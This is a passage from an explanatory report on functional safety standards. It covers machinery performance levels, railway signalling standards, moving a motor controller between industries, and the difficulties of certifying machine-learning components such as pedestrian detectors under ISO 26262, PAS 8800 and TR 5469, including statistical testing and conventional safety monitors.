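- **3:** a design in which no single fault causes the loss of the safety function.
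- **4:** as 3, but the machine also detects the fault in time, or still works safely if undetected faults accumulate.

The categories suited relays and hydraulic valves, but they did not include a failure rate for the circuit. In 2006 ISO kept them and added failure rates. A designer now combines the category with the mean time to dangerous failure of each channel, the diagnostic coverage, and precautions against a common cause disabling both channels. These determine a performance level, which covers a band of failure rates. A single channel without tests can reach level c at most, however reliable its parts are.

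| Performance level | Dangerous failures per hour | Corresponding SIL |
|---|---|---|
| a | 10⁻⁵ to below 10⁻⁴ | None |
| b | 3 × 10⁻⁶ to below 10⁻⁵ | 1 |
| c | 10⁻⁶ to below 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 1 |
| d | 10⁻⁷ to below 10⁻⁶ | 2 |
| e | 10⁻⁸ to below 10⁻⁷ | 3 |

Neither machinery standard uses SIL 4. ISO 13849-1 provides a risk graph for choosing the required level, based on whether the injury would be serious, whether exposure is frequent, and whether people could avoid the harm. For the rotating blade in IEC's guide, the injury is serious, and a cleaner is seldom exposed but could not pull a hand away in time. The graph gives level d, which matches the SIL 2 in the guide.

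For years, IEC 62061 covered only electrical systems, while ISO 13849-1 also covered hydraulics and pneumatics. ISO and IEC tried to merge the two standards in the 2010s but abandoned the project. In 2021 IEC extended its standard to other technologies, which largely removed this technical reason for keeping both. The main reason now is probably habit, since designers know the categories and many standards for particular machines, such as presses, specify a performance level. Companies can also work with both, because IEC's own table gives the required result as either a SIL or a performance level.

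Most manufacturers in the European Union check their own machines and declare that they comply with the law, although an outside body may have to check some dangerous types. Since 2021 IEC has also required a minimum level of independence for the people who verify software and validate the safety functions.

### Railways

European railways use standards from CENELEC, the European Committee for Electrotechnical Standardization. EN 50126, published in two parts in 2017, describes the overall process, and EN 50129 covers electronic signalling systems. The latest edition of EN 50129, CENELEC's *Railway Application* (2026), came out in May and will fully replace the 2018 edition by the end of May 2029. EN 50716, published as CENELEC's *Railway Applications* (2023), covers software for signalling and trains. It replaces EN 50128, which national standards bodies had to withdraw by 30 October 2026.

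The main hazards in signalling are collisions and derailments. An interlocking prevents signallers from setting conflicting routes for two trains. Railway News' *What is EN 50129?* lists interlockings as a typical SIL 4 application and platform screen doors as SIL 2.

Analysts start from a tolerable hazard rate, the highest hourly rate at which a hazard may occur. Suppose a railway will tolerate one collision caused by signalling failures every 100,000 years at a level crossing, or about $1.1 \times 10^{-9}$ per hour. If one in ten failures to close the barriers would lead to a collision, the hazard can occur ten times as often, at $1.1 \times 10^{-8}$ per hour. A single function with this target would need SIL 3. But the barriers may stay open because either the train detection or the barrier control fails. If the two functions share the target equally, each has a limit of $5.7 \times 10^{-9}$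 per hour, and both need SIL 4.

Rail engineers use hourly rates because signalling works continuously. Like an electronic throttle, an interlocking has no separate trip system that provides all of its safety. CENELEC reserves the term "safety function" for functions whose sole purpose is safety, but assigns SILs to a wider group of "safety-related functions". A car committee could have done the same and kept SILs, so the fact that cars mix control and protection does not by itself explain why ISO chose ASILs.

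To obtain acceptance, a supplier writes a safety case, a document showing that the product meets its safety requirements. One safety case can cover a generic product, such as an interlocking computer, and another can cover its configuration for a particular station. Authorities in other countries can then accept the generic product without reassessing it, and the supplier needs new evidence only for the local application.

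For software at SIL 1 and above, CENELEC requires an assessor who is organisationally independent of the project team, although the assessor may work for the supplier. The validator, who must agree or disagree with each software release, must never be the project manager and, at SIL 3 and SIL 4, must not report to the project manager either.

The rail standards share much of this framework with IEC 61508, including the lifecycle, the four SILs and the lists of development techniques for each level. CENELEC calls them the railway equivalent of IEC 61508 and requires no further check against it. But CENELEC published a trial version of EN 50129 in 1998, the year the first parts of IEC 61508 appeared, so its committee cannot simply have adapted a finished document. Techniques de l'Ingénieur's *CENELEC standard EN 50128:2011* also credits earlier French train-control systems, including SACEM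 and the one for the Météor metro line in Paris.

The hardware rules in EN 50129 draw more on signalling practice. In a traditional signalling relay, gravity opens the contacts when the current fails, and the signal turns red. EN 50129 still has special provisions for components that are safe because of their physical properties. At SIL 3 and SIL 4, it requires a system to stay safe after any credible single hardware fault. Although the two standards share vocabulary, IEC 61508 allows a single channel at SIL 3 if its safe failure fraction is high enough.

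Not all railways use the European approach. *The Relationship between the CENELEC Railway Signalling Standards and Other Safety Standards* (Braband, Luedeke and Hirao, 2003) found that SILs were uncommon on American railways and that Japanese engineers emphasised qualitative analysis more than absolute numerical targets.

### One motor controller in two industries

Ward's motor controller, built for cars and then sold to a machine builder, can show how much of a safety rating carries over between industries. The hardware figures are the easier part. If the controller is the 580 FIT design from the earlier calculation, without the self-test, and a factory runs it for 80,000 hours instead of a car's 9,500, hidden failures of the monitor contribute about 1 FIT, up from 0.1. The total is then about 4 FIT, far below the SIL 3 limit of 100 FIT. This assumes constant failure rates, which the supplier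 would have to show for parts that wear out over the longer life.

The intended behaviour is harder to transfer, because a controller that meets its safety goal in a car could still be dangerous in a machine. After a fault, the car's controller might keep delivering reduced torque so that the driver can leave a busy road. In a machine with an open guard, the motor must deliver no torque, because someone's hand may be next to the blade.

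The buyer must also check how the supplier developed the software. The IEC leaves the design of complex programmable parts to IEC 61508 and related standards. IEC 62061 allows machine builders to use subsystems designed to other applicable safety standards, but they need to know the SIL and hourly failure rate of each. The car supplier's PMHF can help with the failure rate, but an ASIL D certificate does not establish the SIL.

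Differences would remain even if a SIL replaced the ASIL. For software, CENELEC requires the same techniques at SIL 3 as at SIL 4, whereas IEC 61508 distinguishes between them. IEC 62061 assigns SILs to safety functions that use hydraulics, but NEK (2017), the Norwegian edition of EN 50126-2, does not allow SILs for non-electronic functions. Motor control also works continuously, so Brown's caveat about the concept of risk reduction applies to it. A SIL from another industry is therefore useful evidence about random failures and a rough guide to how rigorous the development was, but the buyer still has to check the function itself.

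### The four sectors compared

Ward notes that the car industry requires certain safety documents to be reviewed by people with some independence from those who wrote them, and that the highest ASILs also require an independent safety assessment. The table compares these arrangements with those of the other sectors.

| Sector and main hazards | Current standards | Relation to IEC 61508 | How analysts set the level | Who checks |
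|---|---|---|---|---|
| Process plants: fires, explosions, toxic releases | IEC 61511-1 (2016, amended 2017) | Direct implementation | Company's risk target, often with layer-of-protection analysis; SIL 1 to 4 | Mostly the company, with someone from outside the design team |
| Machinery: crushing, cutting | IEC 62061 (2021, amended 2024 and 2026); ISO 13849-1 (2023) | IEC 62061 is a sector standard; ISO 13849-1 adds failure rates to older categories | Scores for severity, exposure and avoidance, plus likelihood in IEC 62061; SIL 1 to 3 or level a to e | Mostly the manufacturer; outside bodies for some dangerous machines |
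| Rail signalling: collisions, derailments | EN 50126 (2017), EN 50129 (2026), EN 50716 (2023) | Sector equivalent, with hardware rules from signalling practice | Tolerable hazard rate per hour; SIL 1 to 4 | Independent assessor, then the safety authority |
| Cars: crashes caused by malfunctions | ISO 26262 (2018) | Adaptation with its own risk classes | Severity, exposure and controllability; ASIL A to D | Independent reviewers, with a safety assessment at the highest ASILs |

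## Applying functional safety to machine learning

The process, machinery, rail and car standards use different levels and metrics, but they share an argument for why equipment that depends on software is safe enough. It has four premises:

1. Engineers can specify in advance how the system must behave.
2. Danger arises when the system deviates from that specification.
3. Prescribed development methods, stricter at higher levels, keep design mistakes acceptably rare.
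4. Hardware fails at random, so it gets a failure rate. Software does not.

A trained model fits this argument badly because nobody writes down the rule it applies. To build a neural network that finds pedestrians in camera images, for example, developers collect labelled images, and a training algorithm adjusts the network's numerical weights until its outputs match most of the labels.

Nobody could write a complete rule for recognizing a pedestrian. *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (Salay and Czarnecki, 2018) discusses two partial rules. An upright figure with a head, a torso, two arms and two legs is almost certainly a pedestrian, but a person in a wheelchair may not match this description. An object 8 feet or taller is almost certainly not a pedestrian, although the tallest man on record was nearly 9 feet tall. A program that looks for legs also needs a definition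 of a leg, which is just as hard to write. Training images cannot replace a specification, because they are a finite set of examples and a specification covers every possible input.

The detector can also miss someone while meeting every specification its developers wrote. This problem is older than machine learning, since cruise-control radar that cannot detect what is around a bend has it too.

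The premise about failure rates causes a different problem. Salay and Czarnecki point out that ISO 26262 tolerates a very low error rate in hardware, because nobody can eliminate random failures. But programmers can fix every software error they find on a known input, so each failed test is serious at any ASIL. A trained detector typically gets some of its test images wrong, and ISO 26262 makes no allowance for an error rate in software.

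### One missed pedestrian, three causes

Suppose a car's detector does not report a woman crossing the road at dusk, and the car fails to brake. The cause could be any of the following.

A damaged memory cell changes one of a neural network's weights. This is a random hardware failure, which ISO 26262 covers fully. Designers can add error-correcting memory and count the remaining faults in the hardware metrics. They can also deliberately alter individual weights to find out which ones matter most.

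Low sun can dazzle a car's camera, and a woman's dark coat can blend into the road, even when every part works as designed. ISO 26262 does not cover this case, but ISO 21448, published in 2022, does. It deals with the "safety of the intended functionality", meaning hazards from the limits of sensors and algorithms and from foreseeable misuse. Engineers look for conditions that expose these limits, then improve the sensors or restrict when the function may operate.

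The woman uses a wheelchair, and the training images contained hardly any wheelchairs. ISO's *Road vehicles* (2024), a specification numbered PAS 8800, addresses such gaps in training data. It extends ISO 26262 to cover malfunctions of AI systems and ISO 21448 to cover their insufficiencies, and it adds a model of what causes the insufficiencies.

The last two causes can be hard to tell apart. More images taken at dusk might have helped the detector handle the low sun, and under ISO 21448 the missing wheelchairs could count as a limit of the algorithm. PAS 8800 covers all three causes when they affect an AI component, so a developer does not have to decide first which one applies.

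A data gap is harder to repair than an ordinary software bug. A programmer can usually correct one function and test that correction separately. Retraining on new wheelchair images may change weights throughout the network and make the detector worse at recognising cyclists, so the developer has to repeat the tests for every other hazard.

### How much of ISO 26262 carried over

Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki made the first detailed comparison in *An Analysis of ISO 26262* (2017). They went through the ten parts of the 2011 edition and found that machine learning affected two, the concept phase and software development. Part 6, on software, listed 75 techniques, 34 of them for individual software units. The researchers sorted these 34 by whether they applied to a trained model directly, after adaptation, or not at all.

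About 40 per cent of the techniques did not apply. For instance, the rule against using one variable name for several purposes has no meaning for a neural network. Code walk-throughs needed adaptation because people cannot read a network as they read a program. Tests that treat the software as a closed box, such as trying values at the edge of the permitted range, worked unchanged. Most of the highly recommended techniques that carried over directly were for the lower ASILs, where they mattered less.

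Salay and colleagues advised ISO to allow machine learning only inside individual components, with conventional software connecting them. They opposed end-to-end systems, in which one network turns camera images directly into steering commands. ISO 26262 assumes a stable hierarchy of parts that assessors can examine one at a time. Any such structure inside an end-to-end network emerges from training and can change arbitrarily when developers retrain the network on slightly different data.

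In 2018 Salay and Czarnecki assessed every requirement of Part 6, this time counting 83 methods. They asked how many of the verification and testing methods would survive if developers lacked either a specification or a model that people could interpret. Their score for each ASIL $a$ is

$$S(a) = \frac{\sum_m C(m)\,R(m,a)}{\sum_m R(m,a)}$$

where $C(m)$ is 1 if method $m$ still works and 0 if it does not, and $R(m,a)$ is 1 for a recommended method and 2 for a highly recommended one. The averages over the four ASILs were:

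| | Verification | Testing |
|---|---|---|
| No specification, but an interpretable model | 50% | 52% |
| A specification, but no interpretable model | 26% | 97% |

A neural pedestrian detector has neither a full specification nor an interpretable model. The study gives no score for that combination, but any method that works without both must also work when only one is missing. Therefore, at most 26 per cent of the weighted verification methods and 52 per cent of the testing methods can still be used.

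The researchers proposed several fixes. They recommended that developers use machine learning only where a full specification is impossible, and that they still write down whatever partial specification they can. This would include changes to the image that must not affect the answer, such as added snow. They also recommended writing requirements for the data set, so that assessors can check the data against them.

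These studies are now mainly of historical interest, because standards committees have since taken up much of the problem. ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise without a malfunction, which Salay and colleagues wanted ISO 26262 to include. PAS 8800 has a chapter on data sets, an annex on the gaps in ISO 26262 for machine learning, and another on identifying software units within neural networks. In *Organization of machine learning based product development as per ISO 26262* (2020), Radlak, Szczepankiewicz and colleagues argued against a stand-alone standard and for fitting the extra work into ISO 26262's existing phases. ISO compromised by making PAS 8800 a separate document that adapts the existing standards.

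### General guidance and the car industry's specification

ISO and IEC published general guidance for all industries in January 2024 as a technical report, TR 5469. India adopted the text unchanged as the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence* (2024). It classifies AI first by how engineers use it:

| Usage level | Role of the AI |
|---|---|
| A1 | Works inside a safety-related system and can make decisions automatically |
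| A2 | Works inside a safety-related system but cannot make decisions automatically, as in some diagnostics |
| B1, B2 | Helps only during development, for a function that can (B1) or cannot (B2) make decisions automatically |
| C | Lies outside the safety function but can affect it indirectly |
| D | Lies outside the safety function and cannot affect it, because designers have separated the two |

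A pedestrian detector that triggers the brakes is at level A1. A network that helps run a chemical reactor, and so changes how often the safety trip has to act, is at level C.

The scheme also assigns the technology to one of three classes. Existing standards are enough for Class I. Class II needs additional methods to achieve the necessary risk reduction, and developers can identify them. No such methods are known for Class III. One product can contain several classes. For example, the program libraries that run a neural network may be Class I while the network itself is Class II or III. At levels A1 to C, the scheme permits learning only during development, so a model that keeps learning in use has to be at level D.

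The scheme helps to organise a project, but the developer must still make the hardest decision, which is whether additional methods reduce the risk enough to put a network in Class II rather than Class III. An annex reviews the software techniques in IEC 61508 and reaches results much like Salay's. Closed-box testing still applies, coding rules work for the libraries but hardly for the model, and formal proof is hardly possible for a whole AI system.

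TR 5469 contains guidance rather than requirements. According to BSI, the British standards body, a joint group of AI and functional safety experts is writing a successor. This successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440 (*Artificial intelligence*), began as a single document, but the committee cancelled that project in May 2024 and split the work into requirements, guidance and examples. The comment period on a committee draft of the examples closed on 11 April 2026. DIN's *Artificial intelligence* explains that developers will use the requirements together with existing functional safety standards. TS 22440 will therefore not replace IEC 61508 or ISO 26262.

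PAS 8800 does not use the classes or usage levels explicitly. Its lifecycle starts after the hazard analysis, which ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 still cover. Developers refine the vehicle's safety requirements into requirements for the AI system, choose an architecture, and then specify, build, verify and maintain the data sets. They test the system and analyse its errors. After release they collect field data, periodically re-evaluate the safety argument, and retrain and reapprove the model if necessary. Much more of the work therefore continues after the car is sold than in the industry Ward described in 2011.

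The larger change is that PAS 8800 relies less on prescribed methods. ISO states in the introduction that it cannot give detailed requirements that would achieve an acceptably low risk, because AI has too many uses and changes too fast. Each project must instead build its own assurance argument, a reasoned case with evidence that the AI system is safe enough. ISO 26262 already requires a safety case, but a developer can rely largely on having followed the prescribed steps. Under PAS 8800, the developer must also argue that the chosen steps were sufficient. ISO's catalogue already lists PAS 8800 as due for revision.

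### Rules in other sectors

The 2010 software part of IEC 61508 includes an entry titled "Artificial intelligence – fault correction", as reproduced in TR 5469, in a table of techniques for software architecture. On its wording, the entry concerns AI that corrects faults, which a pedestrian detector does not do. People often read it too broadly. According to *Functional Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, a blog post by the chipmaker Analog Devices, IEC does not recommend AI above SIL 1 and is neutral at SIL 1. Radlak and colleagues also describe IEC 61508 as recommending against AI algorithms. IEC's summary of changes for the third edition does not mention AI, but it does mention guidance on "data driven systems", which may or may not include trained models.

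The railway software standard, EN 50716, mentions machine learning explicitly but makes no recommendation for or against using it in the architecture of software at "basic integrity", the class below SIL 1. CENELEC (2026) has drafted an amendment that gives examples of AI in areas not critical to safety and guidance on AI tools for writing and checking software. The draft, sent out for comment in April 2026, adds no technical requirements.

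The EU's Machinery Regulation of 2023, which applies from 20 January 2027, requires an outside body to assess safety components that use machine learning and have "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour". The phrase most naturally describes a component that keeps learning in use. Whether it includes a network whose weights the manufacturer fixes before sale is less clear. In the United States, ANSI's *Functional Safety Of Artificial Intelligence For Machinery Applications* (2020) offers guidance for safety engineers and data scientists who have to work together.

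### What testing can establish

If prescribed methods no longer suffice, developers can instead measure the detector's failure rate, though there are good reasons not to rely on the numbers alone. PAS 8800 discusses numerical targets and qualitative arguments together, as parts of the assurance argument.

Suppose a company wants 95 per cent confidence that its detector fails dangerously less than once in 100 million hours. This is the rate that ISO proposes for random hardware failures at ASIL D. If failures occur at a constant rate $\lambda$, the probability of seeing none in $T$ hours is $e^{-\lambda T}$. That probability must be no more than 5 per cent when $\lambda$ is $10^{-8}$ per hour, so

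$$T = \frac{\ln 20}{10^{-8}} \approx 3 \times 10^{8} \text{ hours}$$

A fleet of 1,000 cars would have to drive day and night for 34 years, or about 300 million hours in total, without a failure. A single failure would raise the requirement to about 470 million hours. Retraining produces a new model, so the count would have to start again from zero.

The PMHF target covers only random hardware failures, so a car could meet it even if its detector missed one pedestrian in a hundred.

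Counting encounters instead of hours makes the test much shorter. Suppose that once in 1,000 hours the car meets a pedestrian it will hit unless the detector works. A miss rate of 1 in 100,000 would then meet the target, and 300,000 encounters without a miss would demonstrate that rate with the same confidence. A company might be able to record or simulate that many. TR 5469 similarly suggests testing rare but serious events more often than they occur on the road.

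This shortcut works only if the encounters are independent and resemble what the car will meet in service. Consecutive frames of one video therefore do not count separately. If the test leaves out wheelchair users, even a perfect score is no evidence that the detector recognises them. Even if they appear in one test image in 2,000, a detector that misses all of them can still score 99.9 per cent overall.

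### A conventional monitor around the model

In functional safety, engineers have long handled a part that nobody can fully verify by relying on a simpler one for safety, like the trip on the pressure vessel. They can try the same with a trained model by adding a simpler monitor. In one arrangement, the monitor switches to a conventional backup when it detects a problem. In another, often called a safety cage, it keeps the model's output within safe limits.

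A network that steers a car within its lane is a good candidate for a monitor, because conventional software can limit how far and how fast the wheels turn at each speed. Engineers can specify those limits, program them and verify them at the required ASIL, so all four premises hold for the monitor even though they fail for the network. The approach also supports Salay's advice to confine machine learning to components, since the monitor needs an output it can check.

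Limits tight enough to prevent every dangerous swerve will also prevent some swerves that would avoid a crash. The Bureau of Indian Standards text warns that simple limits can leave a model doing little more than imitating its limiter, which removes the reason for using the model. The monitor must also act early, because a moving car cannot reach a safe state instantly.

There may be no simple way to check whether a detector has missed a pedestrian. A monitor could catch the error only by detecting the pedestrian, so it would have to be a pedestrian detector too.

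Salay and Czarnecki suggest a partial solution, which is to replace the requirement with a stricter one that engineers can specify. A conventional program with radar or laser sensors could detect every obstacle within 10 metres, including every pedestrian, and the car could brake for anything in its path. This would work at low speed, but a car that brakes hard from 50 km/h needs about 12 metres to stop, even if it reacts instantly. A longer detection range would help with people already in the road, but not with a child on the pavement who is about to run out, because the child is not yet in the car's path. To slow down in time, the car has to recognise the child and predict what they may do. Salay and Czarnecki give another exception: if the car cannot avoid hitting one of two obstacles, it has to identify which one is a person.

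The monitor could instead check for signs that the detector has low confidence or that an image differs from the training data. But networks can have high confidence in wrong outputs, and simple boundaries on the input are unlikely to reveal gaps in the training data.

Another option is to add a second detector, trained by a different team on different images. If each detector misses 1 pedestrian in 1,000 and their errors are independent, both will miss the same person once in a million encounters. If they share a tenth of their misses, that rises to once in 10,000, a hundred times as often. If both teams left wheelchair users out of their training images, the detectors would share a far larger fraction of their misses among wheelchair users.
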